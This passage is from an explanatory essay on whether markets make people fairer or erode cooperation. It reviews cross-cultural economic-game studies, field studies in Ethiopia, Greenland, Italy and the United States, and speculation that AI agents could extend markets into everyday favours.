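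The result for religion is weaker. About 89 percent of participants were Christian or Muslim, and many of the others were Hadza, none of whom followed either religion. When Henrich and colleagues compared populations only with others on the same continent, the link between religion and offers disappeared, but the link between markets and offers remained. They call their conclusions about religion tentative. Baumard (2010), in *Are variations in economic games really caused by culture?*, adds that the influence might run the other way, because a universal religion should appeal more to people who already deal with many outsiders.

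People in larger communities were more willing to punish unequal divisions. In the smallest communities, the most common response was to put up with any division, however unequal. According to the researchers' model, in a community of 5,000 it would be to punish or refuse anything less than half. Henrich and colleagues think gossip is enough to keep people in line in a small village, but that larger communities need more people willing to punish.

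The threat of punishment didn't always make people more generous, though. Offers were usually lower in the third-party punishment game than in the dictator game, where nobody could punish. The researchers don't explain why, but the result resembles the cases in which fines and payments weaken people's other reasons for behaving well.

### Could high offers come from fear of refusal?

A selfish proposer who expects responders to refuse low offers has good reason to make a high one. Suppose people in two villages play the ultimatum game for $100, and all the proposers care only about money. Responders in the first village often refuse low offers, while those in the second accept anything.

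| Offer | Chance of acceptance, first village | Proposer's average earnings | Chance of acceptance, second village | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 30% | $27 | 100% | $90 |
| $20 | 55% | $44 | 100% | $80 |
| $30 | 80% | $56 | 100% | $70 |
| $40 | 95% | $57 | 100% | $60 |
| $50 | 100% | $50 | 100% | $50 |

The income-maximising offer is $40 in the first village and $10 in the second. The proposers in the first village look much fairer than those in the second, but they are just as selfish.

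In the first study, Henrich and colleagues used the offers that responders had refused to estimate what a selfish person should offer in each of eight groups. The Hadza and the Sangu, a group of Tanzanian farmers, offered roughly that amount. The other six groups offered more.

They might have done so to be safe, since a refusal would leave them with nothing. But most people would have to be absurdly averse to risk for this to explain their offers. The Shona in Zimbabwe, for example, would have to value about an even chance of winning $9 at four cents, when it is worth about $4.50 on average.

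If proposers didn't know how likely responders were to refuse, fear of refusal is harder to rule out as a reason for their offers. In most of these groups, the average offer was only slightly above the one that would have paid best under very pessimistic assumptions about responders. The Machiguenga, for instance, offered 26 percent on average, and the best-paying offer under those assumptions was 25 percent. People may have guessed the highest offer that anyone might refuse and then offered slightly more, which could reflect caution as easily as generosity.

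Dictator games remove this fear, but the first study included only three. The Orma gave 31 percent, the Tsimane 32 percent and the Hadza 20 percent. All three groups gave less than they had offered in the ultimatum game, but well above nothing.

The second study was a much better test of whether people in market communities made high offers only because they feared refusal. The link between markets and offers was at least as strong in the dictator game, where recipients can't refuse, as in the other two games. In the games with punishment, the link stayed the same when Henrich and colleagues accounted for each population's average willingness to punish. If anything, responders from communities that bought more of their food were more willing to accept low offers.

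This is good evidence that fear of refusal doesn't explain the pattern. Players could still have worried about what the researchers thought of them, or about neighbours finding out, but extra tests of anonymity suggested these worries weren't the main reason either.

### How far fifteen averages can go

With only 15 populations, the strength of the link is very uncertain. The correlation between market integration and average dictator offers was 0.72, with a 95 percent interval from 0.4 to 1.0, so markets could account for about a sixth of the variation between populations or nearly all of it. The populations also aren't fully independent. Seven are in Africa, including four in Kenya, and neighbouring peoples may share customs unrelated to trade. However, the link remained after the researchers controlled for differences between continents.

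The populations were mostly places where an anthropologist already worked, not a random sample. In their supplement to the second study, Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010) say that each researcher decided which villages to use, although participants within a village were mostly a random sample and few people refused. There is no sign that the researchers chose sites to favour their theory. They added a second New Guinea population, the Sursurunga, to check whether the Au's unusually high offers were a fluke. The Sursurunga also made high offers despite buying little food, which weakened the overall pattern. Without the Au, market integration would have accounted for 71 percent of the variation in dictator offers instead of 52 percent.

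Procedures are less of a worry in the second study, which used fixed scripts and tested whether each player understood the rules. In the first study, procedures varied more. To explain the game to the Aché, for example, the researcher compared it to the way they share the fat of game animals. This comparison is similar to a label like "Community Game" and may have raised their offers. But average offers still differed when Henrich used the same procedure with the Machiguenga (26 percent), the Mapuche of Chile (34 percent) and students in Los Angeles (48 percent).

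The share of calories people buy is also an imperfect measure of their experience with markets. The Samburu, who herd animals in Kenya, buy 69 percent of their calories, while the Gusii, Kenyan farmers who also work for wages, buy only 28 percent because they grow so much of their own food. It isn't obvious that the Samburu deal with more strangers. Flour bought from a cousin also counts the same as flour bought in a supermarket.

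Students complicate the link between markets and fairness. They buy nearly all their food, but they typically give only 20 to 30 percent in dictator games, about what the Hadza and Tsimane gave. Other adults in industrial societies give 40 to 50 percent. Age may explain part of the gap, since people seem to become fairer until their early twenties. Still, two groups within one market society can differ almost as much as the least and most generous populations in the second study.

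Places with more trade also tend to have more courts, police, schools and roads. In the first study, market integration had a correlation of 0.91 with political complexity. The second study adjusted for education, wealth and community size, but not for how well the law works or how far the government reaches. Courts, for example, may have made people fair to strangers and also made trade safe, and the study can't rule this out.

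Trade may also have spread most easily among people who were already fair to strangers. In 2005, Henrich and colleagues wrote that they had "no way of knowing" which caused which. In a 2016 Evonomics essay, Henrich argued that later research, including a study of Ethiopian herders living at different distances from a market, shows that markets do change people.

### What people think the game is about

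Players in these games receive money from a researcher and have to divide it with someone they can't identify. Nobody tells them who deserves the money, and Baumard thinks they rely on everyday experience to decide. Someone who often shares goods or invests with others may assume that the second player has a right to part of the money, while someone who doesn't may see the money as a gift to keep. On this account, people everywhere have the same sense of fairness and disagree only about whose money it is.

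Results from the Orma provide some support for this. They called the public goods game "the harambee game" after their custom of collecting money for schools and roads, to which richer households are expected to give more. Richer Orma did contribute more in this game, but they didn't offer more in the ultimatum game, which hadn't reminded them of the custom. If wealth had simply made people more generous, richer Orma should have given more in both games.

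Henrich and colleagues largely agree with Baumard that people use local rules to make sense of the games, but they disagree about whether people have also internalized those rules. In *Homo Æqualis*, Barr, Wallace and colleagues (2009) tested whether a simpler explanation, that some peoples dislike inequality more than others, could account for how people played the same three games in 15 societies. Most, but not all, of the theory's predictions held up, and uncertainty and a desire for revenge may also have affected how people played.

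The dispute about markets depends less on how deeply people hold the rules than on how widely they apply them. Someone who offers half to an anonymous player may have learned to split money fairly with strangers, but that doesn't show they would take in a sick neighbour. According to *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* (2016), earlier studies with anonymous games had found little match between how people in small-scale societies played and how they cooperated in real life. The study found a closer match in games where players shared with people they knew.

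### Villages of one people

Lamba and Mace objected in 2011 that studies comparing societies may only be comparing the villages researchers happened to visit, if villages of the same people differ as much as whole societies do. They had run public goods games in villages of the Pahari Korwa in India, where about 4 percent of the variation in contributions of money was between villages. They considered this roughly comparable to the 12 percent between societies in Henrich's first study, and argued that local circumstances such as population size could explain differences that others had attributed to culture.

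The researchers' reply, *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2012), points out that 11 of the 16 sites in the second phase of their project had more than one community, so they could separate the two kinds of variation. The remaining variation, which the table leaves out, was between individuals.

| Offers in the second phase | Variation between sites | Variation between communities within a site |
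|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Ultimatum game | 23.5% | 3.0% |
| Third-party punishment game | 10.0% | 4.3% |

They also object to comparing results from different games. Among the Tsimane, differences between villages accounted for 27 percent of the variation in public goods contributions but only 13 percent of the variation in ultimatum offers.

The table is good evidence against the claim that the societies differ only because of which villages the researchers visited. But in the dictator and ultimatum games, no site had more than four communities, so the estimates of variation within sites are rough. The Tsimane figure also gives the claim some support, because differences between five Tsimane villages accounted for about as large a share of the variation in ultimatum offers as differences between the 15 societies did in the first study.

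The Tsimane villages also allow a more direct test of the effect of markets, because they lie at different distances from San Borja, the only town where people can buy goods or find paid work. Michael Gurven found that villages nearer the town were no fairer in either game. How people played depended heavily on which village they lived in, and village still mattered when he and his colleagues studied nine villages and allowed for size, distance and other differences. So the pattern across societies didn't appear within this one, perhaps because none of the villages traded enough for it to show.

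Other comparisons show that local habits can matter a lot even when market access is the same. In the Ecuadorian village of Conambo, Achuar and Quichua people live together and intermarry, yet the Achuar offered 43 percent on average and the Quichua 25 percent. The researcher paired players at random, so both groups faced the same risk of refusal. Only about 15 pairs from each group played, but markets can hardly explain such a large gap between neighbours.

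Who people live with may matter too. After a land reform in Zimbabwe in the 1980s, some Shona families moved to new villages where they had fewer relatives. In the first study, resettled villagers offered 45 percent and those who had stayed offered 41 percent. *More Fair Play in an Ultimatum Game after Resettlement in Zimbabwe* (2013) reanalysed the games of 234 villagers with a model that separates concern for fairness from mistakes about which choices earn the most money, and it also attributes fairer play to resettlement. Living among people who aren't kin may encourage fairness even without more trade, though the families who moved may have been different to begin with.

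Kinship may also affect cooperation in other ways. In *Cooperation is related to dispersal patterns in Sino-Tibetan populations* (2015), 720 people in 36 villages played dictator, public goods and resource games. The paper links differences in cooperation to how many women leave their home village. Researchers comparing a few trading villages with a few farming ones could easily mistake such differences for an effect of markets.

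The analysis of folklore from 943 pre-industrial groups doesn't rely on only a few societies, and its results are consistent with Henrich's. But it examines people's stories rather than their behaviour, and the direction of causation is just as uncertain.

### Fair to strangers, less generous at home

A low offer to a stranger may not be selfish. Imagine that two people each receive $100 in a dictator game. A villager gives $20 to the anonymous player and later shares $50 of the remaining $80 with relatives and neighbours. A town dweller gives $50 to the anonymous player and later gives relatives and neighbours $10. The researchers would see only the offers of 20 and 50 percent and conclude that the town dweller was fairer, even though the villager gave away $70 in all and the town dweller $60.

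In his essay for Evonomics, Henrich says the games measure "market norms", not generosity towards family or loyalty to friends. He interprets low offers in small-scale societies as people favouring their families and local networks over strangers. This is why he thinks both sides of the old argument about commerce are partly right.

Fairness to strangers can require people to do less for those close to them. A shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price can't give his cousins a discount, and an official who hires the best applicant has to turn down a less qualified nephew. Henrich points out that markets depend on people resisting pressure to favor family and friends, and that nepotism and corruption can make markets collapse when they don't.

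Small communities often have good reasons for putting known people first. *Know your neighbor* (2018) describes remote villages in Sierra Leone where the government has little reach and gifts and obligations between patrons and their dependants govern much of daily life. People's obligations there depend on who the other person is. An anonymous game hides who the other player is, so a low offer may only mean that the person making it knows of no obligation to them.

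This resembles Montesquieu's view that commerce gives people a sense of exact justice but makes them charge for small kindnesses. The second study supports the first half of that view. In the dictator game, people who trade also gave more money to someone who had no claim on it, which Montesquieu offered no reason to expect.

The idea that people share less with relatives and neighbours where markets are more developed is still mostly conjecture. Henrich's games can't show this, because the players never knew who would get the money. We also can't assume that people outside markets are generous to their neighbours. The Machiguenga and Tsimane share little beyond the family, while the whalers of Lamalera rank high on both trade and cooperation. To find out whether generosity to strangers replaces generosity to relatives and neighbours, researchers would have to run the same games in many communities,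 sometimes with an anonymous partner and sometimes with a named cousin or neighbour.

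## Does living with markets change people over time?

Trading and non-trading communities can come to differ in honesty without anyone changing. Imagine two villages, one beside a market and one a day's walk away, each with 50 honest and 50 dishonest people. Honest traders do well at the market, so 20 honest people move to the village beside it and 20 dishonest people move to the distant one. Now 70 percent of the people near the market are honest, compared with 30 percent of those far from it. A researcher who arrived later might wrongly conclude that trade had made people more honest.

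To rule this out, researchers need people to gain access to markets for reasons unrelated to their values, ideally by lottery. Failing that, it may be enough that a general or a railway company brought the market to their area for its own reasons. Comparisons between countries rarely meet this condition, because countries that free their markets often change their laws and governments at about the same time, and their citizens may have voted for the change. This makes it hard to identify the cause of any decline in values that such comparisons find.

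### A lottery for market access

The closest thing to an ideal test is a trial near Kananga, a city of about 1.6 million people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The roads are so bad that travelling 50 kilometres by motorbike can take four hours, and most villages can't afford a motorbike. *Markets and the Making of ‘Modern’ Sensibilities?* (Jaravel, Ngoma and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan to study a local charity that takes villagers to the city's largest market every week. Of 200 villages, 100 chosen at random get the trips and the other 100 serve as a comparison group.

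About six months after the trips end, the researchers plan to survey 2,800 villagers and have them play dictator games and a game in which they can cheat. The other player will sometimes be a relative and sometimes a stranger, so the games should show whether people become fairer to strangers at their relatives' expense. If villages differ about as much as communities within one society did in Henrich's dictator games, 600 participants on each side would give the researchers a good chance of detecting a fairly small effect of 0.2.

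The team's abstract for *Politics, Culture, and Values* (2026), a January conference session of the American Economic Association, describes the trial but gives no results. Even a clear result would apply only to changes that happen quickly. Jaravel and colleagues point out that writers such as Durkheim worried about the whole shift to industrial society, and that trips to a city market are unlikely to have similar effects.

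### Markets that began as army camps

In the late nineteenth century, the Ethiopian ruler Menelik conquered the Arsi Oromo, who herd livestock in the mountains south of Addis Ababa. He chose sites for his military camps because they were easy to defend, not because they were good for trade or because the neighbours were trustworthy. The soldiers and their families gave people a reason to trade, and the markets that grew up there outlasted the camps.

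Some Arsi groups happen to live an hour's walk from one of these markets, and others live five hours away. *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules* (Rustagi, 2024) compares people from the same clan who use the same market but live at different distances from it. Rustagi had 720 people from 52 groups play a public goods game in anonymous pairs. They said how much of 6 birr (a little under a day's wage) they would contribute for every amount their partner might contribute. Rustagi scored each person on how consistently they contributed more when their partner contributed more. A perfect conditional cooperator scores 1, and someone who never contributes scores 0. As in Bernold and colleagues' experiment, pessimism about partners couldn't affect these answers.

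The groups also manage their forests together. Members take turns patrolling, although nobody checks that they do, and some groups ban grazing for part of the year so that young trees can grow. The table shows how much each outcome changes when people live 1.1 hours farther from the market.

| | Average | Change with another 1.1 hours' walk |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation score | 0.50 | −0.18 |
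| Contribution without knowing the partner's choice | 2.1 birr | −0.6 |
| Contribution expected from the partner | 2.7 birr | −0.65 |
| Forest patrols per month | 27.8 hours | −6 |
| Grazing ban per year | 1.5 months | −0.8 |

These differences are large. If each hour's walk mattered equally, the average score would be about 0.8 in a group one hour from the market and 0.14 in a group five hours away. The differences are also spillovers, because patrolling a forest is unrelated to selling a cow, and they go in the direction the civilising view predicts.

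Honest families could have moved closer to the markets, as in the example of the two villages. But Arsi men traditionally stay on their ancestors' land, and elders told Rustagi that households had rarely moved between groups in the past 60 years. Groups near the markets also aren't noticeably larger or better educated than those far away.

The forest results could also be due to theft. People sell firewood and charcoal at these markets, so a forest close to one may attract more thieves and need more guarding. But that wouldn't explain the results of the game. Because there are only three markets, something else about the land around them could matter too, though the pattern remained after Rustagi adjusted for altitude and for the distance to schools, mosques and government offices.

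Distance to a market doesn't have this effect everywhere. Among the Tsimane in Bolivia, people in villages closer to town were no fairer in Gurven's games. Rustagi studied a different behaviour, but the contrast is still a reason not to generalise from one group of Ethiopian herders.

### Hunters and office workers in the same village

*Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco, 2023) compared neighbours in 13 villages and towns in Greenland, where some people live mainly by hunting and fishing and others have jobs and shop at the supermarket. In 2018, 543 people rolled a die in private and received 10 kroner ($1.50) for each spot they reported. If everyone were honest, the average payout would be about 35 kroner.

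The researchers randomly assigned people to three versions of the game. The first version mentioned nobody else. In the second, people learned that any of the 60 kroner they didn't take would go to another participant. In the third, they also learned that this participant lived in their village. The table combines the first two versions and gives approximate averages, calculated from the differences the researchers estimated in an earlier version of the study.

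| | No co-villager mentioned | Co-villager loses out |
|---|---|---|
| Eats mostly wild food | 41 kroner | 34 kroner |
| Eats mostly bought food | 37 kroner | 36 kroner |
| Hunts, fishes or works on boats | 45 kroner | 34 kroner |
| Has another kind of job | 37 kroner | 36 kroner |

People in the traditional economy cheated quite a lot, but not at the expense of their own village. People in the market economy treated everyone much the same. Their average of 37 kroner may reflect a little cheating, or just lucky rolls.

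When a co-villager stood to lose, market participants reported only about 2 kroner more than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So there is no clear sign that they treated their own village worse, as we might expect if markets made people fairer to strangers but less decent to those around them. The game measured only whether people cheated a neighbour, though, not whether they refused to help one.

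The comparison is less convincing as evidence that markets change people. People who distrust outsiders may choose to hunt rather than work in an office. Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco repeated the analysis with only people who still lived where they were born, because those people had less choice of occupation. The differences between hunters and other workers remained, but the differences by diet were no longer statistically significant in this smaller group. The researchers also tried to isolate the part of market participation that came from the size of people's birthplace and where their parents were born. These estimates pointed the same way but were very imprecise, and growing up in a tiny settlement could affect how people treat outsiders in ways unrelated to markets.

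### Folktales and lost letters

*Market exposure and human morality* (Enke, 2023) covers far more societies, using folklore from 943 pre-industrial groups. Enke searched summaries of each group's traditional stories for concepts related to trade and money, and for others related to helping, trust, fairness and guilt. Groups whose stories scored one standard deviation higher on markets scored 0.29 higher on prosocial behaviour and 0.41 higher on trust. But the link is loose. Markets account for about 3 percent of the variation in prosocial behaviour that remains after allowing for the continent and the number of stories.

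Enke then tried to separate the effect of markets on morals from the effect of morals on markets. Groups traded more if they lived near old trade routes or in places with varied vegetation, where neighbours had different goods to exchange. It is hard to see why people with particular morals would have settled in such places. When Enke used only the differences in trade that these two features predict, the link between markets and values such as fairness and tolerance grew from between 0.40 and 0.45 to between 1.3 and 1.8.

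An estimate that triples like this deserves suspicion. Perhaps folklore is such a rough measure of trade that the simple comparison understates the effect. But trade routes may also have changed people's morals through something other than trade. Enke's data on routes come from a study of how trade spread Islam, and a new religion could also change a group's stories about fairness. Word counts can mislead too, because a tale about a trustworthy merchant can score the same as one about a swindler, and a single story about a merchant who keeps a promise can raise a group's scores for both markets and trust.

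Baldassarri (2020) left 5,980 apparently lost letters in 188 Italian communities to measure what people do when they don't know they are in an experiment. People returned more of the letters where market exchange was dominant. They returned letters addressed to foreigners as often as those addressed to Italians, and communities that returned many of one kind also returned many of the other. As in Greenland, consideration for outsiders didn't seem to come at the expense of insiders.

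Wealth may explain some of this. *Lost Letter Measure of Variation in Altruistic Behaviour in 20 Neighbourhoods* (Holland, Silva and Mace, 2012) found that in London, the odds of someone returning a letter were 91 percent lower in the poorest neighbourhoods than in the wealthiest. If people returned 90 percent of letters in a wealthy neighbourhood, that would mean about 45 percent in a poor one. London's poor neighbourhoods are also part of a market economy, so return rates can differ widely for reasons that have little to do with trade.

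Another Italian study found smaller regional differences than we might expect if commerce generally made people kinder. In *Was Banfield right?*, Conzo (2021) compared people from the richer, more commercial north with people from the south in a nationwide laboratory experiment. Northerners were more trustworthy, mainly because southerners returned less money when someone had sent them a large amount. But the two groups were similar in altruism, cooperation and trust.

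### Railways and family care

The United States built a national market unusually fast, so researchers can follow the same places as they became better connected. In *Doux Commerce*, Posch and Raz studied the period from 1850 to 1920 using censuses, newspapers, election returns and tax records. A county that builds a railway may already have an outward-looking population. To avoid this problem, they used changes in market access that were unrelated to railway building nearby, according to their earlier draft, *Markets Make Humans WEIRDer* (2024). For example, a new bridge 300 miles away could improve a county's connection to Chicago.

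Counties that gained market access became more tolerant and more trusting of strangers. Slashdot's *Do Markets Make Us Moral?*, a summary of the research, adds that people there became more likely to marry outside their local community, and that trust was measured from the language of local newspapers. The marriage evidence is harder to dismiss, because newspapers may not reflect their readers' views.

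Families in better-connected places also did less to care for vulnerable relatives. This is the best evidence so far for the idea that people become fairer to strangers but do less for those close to them. The studies in Greenland and Italy found no such trade-off, but they measured honesty and small favours, which require much less of people than looking after an ageing parent.

A fall in family care or sharing doesn't necessarily mean that people care less about each other. Suppose a hunter kills an animal with 100 kilograms of meat, and his family can eat 20 before the rest spoils. He loses almost nothing by giving away the other 80, and his neighbours will feed his family when his own hunt fails. If a trader starts paying cash for meat, the hunter can sell what he would have given away and save the money for a bad week instead of relying on his neighbours. He may then share less even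 if he is as fond of them as before.

The neighbours could still be worse off. A widow who can't hunt used to get meat from the scheme, and she has nothing to sell to the trader. She could go hungry unless people keep sharing for other reasons or something else, such as a pension, replaces the scheme. Sharing can last a long time alongside trade. Greenland's hunters sell some of their catch, often to people they know, and communities still have rules for dividing large prey.

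Family care could have declined because people felt less obliged to provide it, because children had moved away for work, or because families could pay for help. We can't tell from the American evidence which of these happened, and only the first would clearly support the corrosion view.

### What people sell and who enforces the deal

Markets don't all have the same effect. Three other markets near the Arsi livestock markets mainly sell goods such as metal pots, polyester textiles and rubber boots. Living closer to these didn't make people more cooperative. People who lived closer did visit them and were somewhat better off, so Rustagi thinks wealth and contact with outsiders can't explain the effect of the livestock markets.

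Rustagi thinks the difference is that a buyer can see a crack in a boot but not an illness in a cow. There are no vets to check the animals, and people don't think of going to the police. The market in Dodola attracts about 5,000 people, so a buyer whose cow dies has little hope of finding the seller again. Trade works only if most sellers resist the temptation to cheat. People who live far from the markets sell to neighbours instead, and a neighbour who cheats may be unwelcome at weddings and funerals.

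A second test supports this explanation less strongly. Each livestock market lasts two days, with animals sold on the first and other goods on the second. People who often went on the first day were more cooperative and patrolled the forest more, while going on the second day had little relation to either. But attendance on either day was associated with having grazing rules. People also choose which day to attend, so this comparison lacks the study's main strength.

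It isn't obvious why people would learn honesty rather than cheating in a market full of chances to cheat strangers. Part of the reason may be that the Arsi are not complete strangers to each other. When two Arsi meet, they ask about each other's clan before asking names, and someone who has been sold a sick cow can warn others against the seller's whole clan. Without the clans, people might learn to cheat first in the same market.

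Rustagi's explanation of how markets change people also seems to have shifted. Jaravel and colleagues describe a 2021 paper in which Rustagi used evidence from Ethiopian meat markets to argue that sellers become trustworthy to win repeat customers. In the newer paper, people near markets rarely deal with the same person twice, while those far away rely on repeated dealings. The evidence that livestock markets changed people is therefore stronger than the evidence about how they did it.

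The Congo trial may help to settle this. Some villagers get a stall inside the market, where customers can find them again, and others sell by the roadside or while walking around. Those with stalls should change more if people learn to be trustworthy by dealing with repeat customers, but not if brief contact with many strangers is enough.

Enforcement matters in the laboratory too. *Market Institutions and the Evolution of Culture* describes an experiment in which every deal in one market was automatically enforced, while in another people could break their promises. Both groups trusted people in general equally, but those without enforcement learned to distinguish the trustworthy from the untrustworthy, while those with it came to treat everyone more or less alike.

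Some trade does lasting damage. Rustagi cites Nunn and Wantchekon's 2011 work on how slavery eroded trust in Africa. A trade that gives people a reason to kidnap or sell their neighbours makes it dangerous to trust anyone, whereas the livestock markets rewarded sellers whose clans had a good name. The slave trade is an extreme case, but it rules out any simple claim that exposure to trade makes people more trusting.

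### How quickly people change

Posch and Raz found that Americans who moved to better-connected places adapted rapidly, especially if they were exposed to commerce. They compared how people changed after moving to places with more or less market access, which is more reliable than comparing them only after they arrived. But people who moved to a commercial city may have been planning to live differently anyway.

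Other evidence of quick change comes from finance. Rustagi mentions experiments by Jha, Shayo and Weiss in which trading financial assets had short-term effects on political attitudes and trust. If a few weeks of trading can change how people see others, at least some of the effect of markets doesn't take generations to appear.

The Ethiopian study is less informative about how quickly markets change people, because the markets are about a century old. Distance to a market made a similar difference among younger and older people. Older people have had much longer to learn from the market themselves, so Rustagi takes this similarity as indirect evidence that parents pass their values on. But we would see the same pattern if people learned what they needed in their first few years of trading and changed little afterwards.

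None of these studies shows norms collapsing after markets arrive. Greenland is probably the most relevant case, because Danish authorities began modernising it rapidly in the mid-twentieth century. Two or three generations later, the people most involved in the market economy were more honest than others when dealing with outsiders.

That is somewhat reassuring, but most of these studies would miss a general decline. Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco compared people within villages in a single year. If the arrival of supermarkets and wage labour had made everyone in Greenland less willing to help each other, hunters and office workers alike, their comparison would not detect it. Comparing Arsi groups today has the same limitation. To detect a general decline, researchers would have to measure how people treat each other before a market arrives and for years afterwards. The Congo trial includes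 a measurement from before, but its last one comes only about six months after the trips end.

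## Would AI-driven markets wear down cooperation?

Markets reached the herders of Ethiopia and the hunters of Greenland from outside. AI could spread markets within rich countries by putting prices on things that people there still settle through favours, habits and rules, such as who can borrow a ladder or how late a party can go on.

Most of these things have no price because agreeing on one is too much trouble. Suppose someone would pay up to $10 to borrow a neighbour's ladder for an afternoon, and the neighbour would lend it for $6. A price of $8 would leave each of them $2 better off. But if each spends ten minutes settling the price, the payment and what happens if the ladder breaks, and each values that time at $3, the deal isn't worth making.

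Economists call this trouble transaction costs. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents, programs that can search, negotiate and pay on someone's behalf, could make these costs very small. (The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle disputes over things like pollution privately if bargaining took little trouble.) They expect agents to allow "negotiations over small purchases that would previously have been economically infeasible". The loan of the ladder becomes worth arranging if two agents can do it for a few cents.

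Whether this harms cooperation depends partly on what the deal replaces. If the borrower would otherwise never have asked to borrow the ladder, both people gain and no goodwill is lost. Someone who holds the corrosion view should worry about deals that replace a favour, where the neighbour would have lent the ladder for nothing.

AI may also lead to new charges for things it makes too easy to do. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to flood employers with job applications and social media with posts, and think platforms may respond by charging for each post. The internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge AI agents for visiting their pages.

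Marginal Revolution's *Will there be a Coasean singularity?* sums up the prospect as "AI for markets in everything". But Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to catch on first in markets that already use human agents or large platforms, such as housing and recruitment, where there are few favours to replace. People may also enjoy some of the effort that agents would save them. When presenting the work at a workshop, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) mentioned an essay by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut about going out to buy envelopes, in which he enjoyed the errand itself.

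### Paying for clean air

The most detailed hopeful case is Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote it in a personal capacity. He imagines a delivery truck planning a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's AI agent asks a high price for using the street, and the truck's agent either pays this "clean air fee" or chooses another route. If a neighbour in labour has to get to hospital, the agents drop the price. In another of his examples, a developer who wants to put up an ugly building has to find out what homeowners would accept to allow it.

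Krier expects people to start by using agents for smaller things, such as setting the office thermostat or dividing household chores. Not all of this would involve money. Flatmates' agents could presumably divide the chores without anyone paying, and Krier also wants agents to give everyone an equal say on questions such as the character of a neighbourhood.

Other writers have similar hopes. In a research programme for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) imagines agents that "cheaply mobilise, negotiate, and verify on our behalf". Cosmos Institute's *The Division of Judgment* compares social life to a vast chessboard that agents could search for good deals. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) is more cautious. It argues that market incentives could steer AI agents towards socially useful behaviour, but only with suitable institutions, including a robust reputation system.

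Krier answers objections about whether poorer people could afford good agents, who should hold which rights to begin with, whether governments would keep their promises, and what to do about catastrophic risks that nobody should be able to buy the right to impose. He doesn't address crowding out. Crowding out probably matters little for the delivery company, which had no goodwill towards the street to lose. It could matter more for a neighbour who used to keep the music down out of consideration and now sees paying for noise as permission to make it.

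Krier could reply that the price was wrong. The day-care centres in Haifa guessed how large the fine should be. An agent with information about how much the teachers minded staying late could have charged parents enough to compensate the teachers, and then extra lateness wouldn't have hurt them.

That seems right for anything the agents can price well. But Krier's example also depends on goodwill. The road clears for the woman in labour because the neighbours "actually value her getting through fast". Agents can only pass on concern that people already have. If paying for everything else slowly made neighbours care less about each other, emergencies would get more expensive too.

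### How a bar empties

*Baumol's Sawdust*, an essay from the Meaning Alignment Institute, gives a reason to worry about AI-driven markets that doesn't depend on people becoming less kind. The title refers to the sawdust that merchants mixed into coffee in the early 1800s, and to the economist William Baumol. He pointed out that a string quartet needs as many musicians as it did a century ago, so live music becomes relatively expensive as machines make other things cheaper.

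The essay applies this to personal services. A therapist charges $200 a session, and an app offers something similar for $10 a month. Many people try the app first and may never find out what it lacks. The therapist is left with a smaller group of clients who will pay $300 or $350, while the app keeps getting cheaper. Meaning Alignment's *Coasean Compression*, an earlier essay in the series, argues that markets are bad at supplying what the app lacks because nobody can write it into a contract. For example, a dating app can promise access to other users but not love.

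Meaning Alignment thinks cheap substitutes also empty the places where people meet. When a few regulars stay at home with Netflix and a takeaway, the others are more likely to have a wasted evening, so some of them stay at home too.

A small change can have a large effect in this way. Suppose ten people go to a bar every Thursday. The keenest will go even if nobody else does, the next needs at least one other person there, the next needs two, and so on up to the least keen, who needs all nine. As long as all ten go, everyone is satisfied. Then the person who needs four others finds an AI companion and stops going. The least keen person now has only eight others there, so they stop too. That leaves too few for the next least keen, and so on until only four people are left. Five of the six who stopped never used the AI companion and like the others as much as before.

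The essay adds that people who can't get what they want may come to prefer what is available. Someone who grew up with dating apps may think this is how dating works.

Meaning Alignment gives some evidence that cheap entertainment matters, but also suggests limits to the argument. The political scientist Robert Putnam attributed about a quarter of the decline in American civic life since 1965 to television and about half to the deaths of an older, more active generation. The decline also began long before the internet. The essay describes forces in the other direction too, such as young people who organise phone-free parties. It is hard to say whether AI will keep more people away from bars than television did.

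The bar example is also a problem for anyone who wants to settle the dispute with experiments on market labels. The bar could empty without anyone thinking of an AI companion as a market transaction, so it could empty even if researchers proved that market wording has no effect on anyone.

### Warnings about norms

Some writers warn more directly that AI could wear down social norms. Nicholas Christakis, a sociologist at Yale, writes in *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI* (2023) that AI could have "a big impact on the social norms that have evolved over millennia". He gives the example of children who hear their parents bark orders at Alexa and learn to talk to people that way. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that filling human roles with agents that ignore norms "risks fraying the matrix of informal understandings and reciprocal expectations" on which social order depends.

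These warnings are mainly about machines that join in social life without following its rules, which could do harm even if no money changed hands. Connective Tissue's *What Money Can't Buy* does criticize markets, but it doesn't mention AI. It applies Sandel's argument to businesses that sell friendship and belonging, such as "friendship coaches" at $200 an hour, and argues that treating human connection as a market good corrupts it.

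### Five steps from AI to worse behaviour

The claim that AI will make people less cooperative by extending markets combines these two complaints. It needs five things to be true.

| Step | Evidence that bears on it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI puts prices on more of life | Economic forecasts and a few early examples, such as charges for visiting web pages | Nobody knows how many of the new prices will replace favours |
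| People experience this as a market | Experiments with market labels, money cues and price tags | Participants saw the label or the price, which agents may hide |
| They behave less prosocially in it | Experiments with payments, fines and trading | Results vary with the size of the payment and whether refusing can prevent the harm |
| The change spills over into the rest of life | Follow-ups after payments or trading stopped, and field studies of spillover | Most experiments follow people for months at most |
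| No gain in fairness to strangers makes up for it | Comparisons of communities with more and less trade | People in those communities did their own trading |

A five-step argument like this is less likely to hold than any one of its steps. If each step had a 70 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all five were true would be about 17 percent (0.7⁵). The 70 percent is made up, but someone who finds every step plausible could still reasonably doubt the conclusion.

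On the other hand, a small effect could add up if AI agents made thousands of small deals a year for each person. Or people might get used to the deals and stop reacting to them. We can't tell which would happen from an experiment with one payment.

### When nobody sees the price

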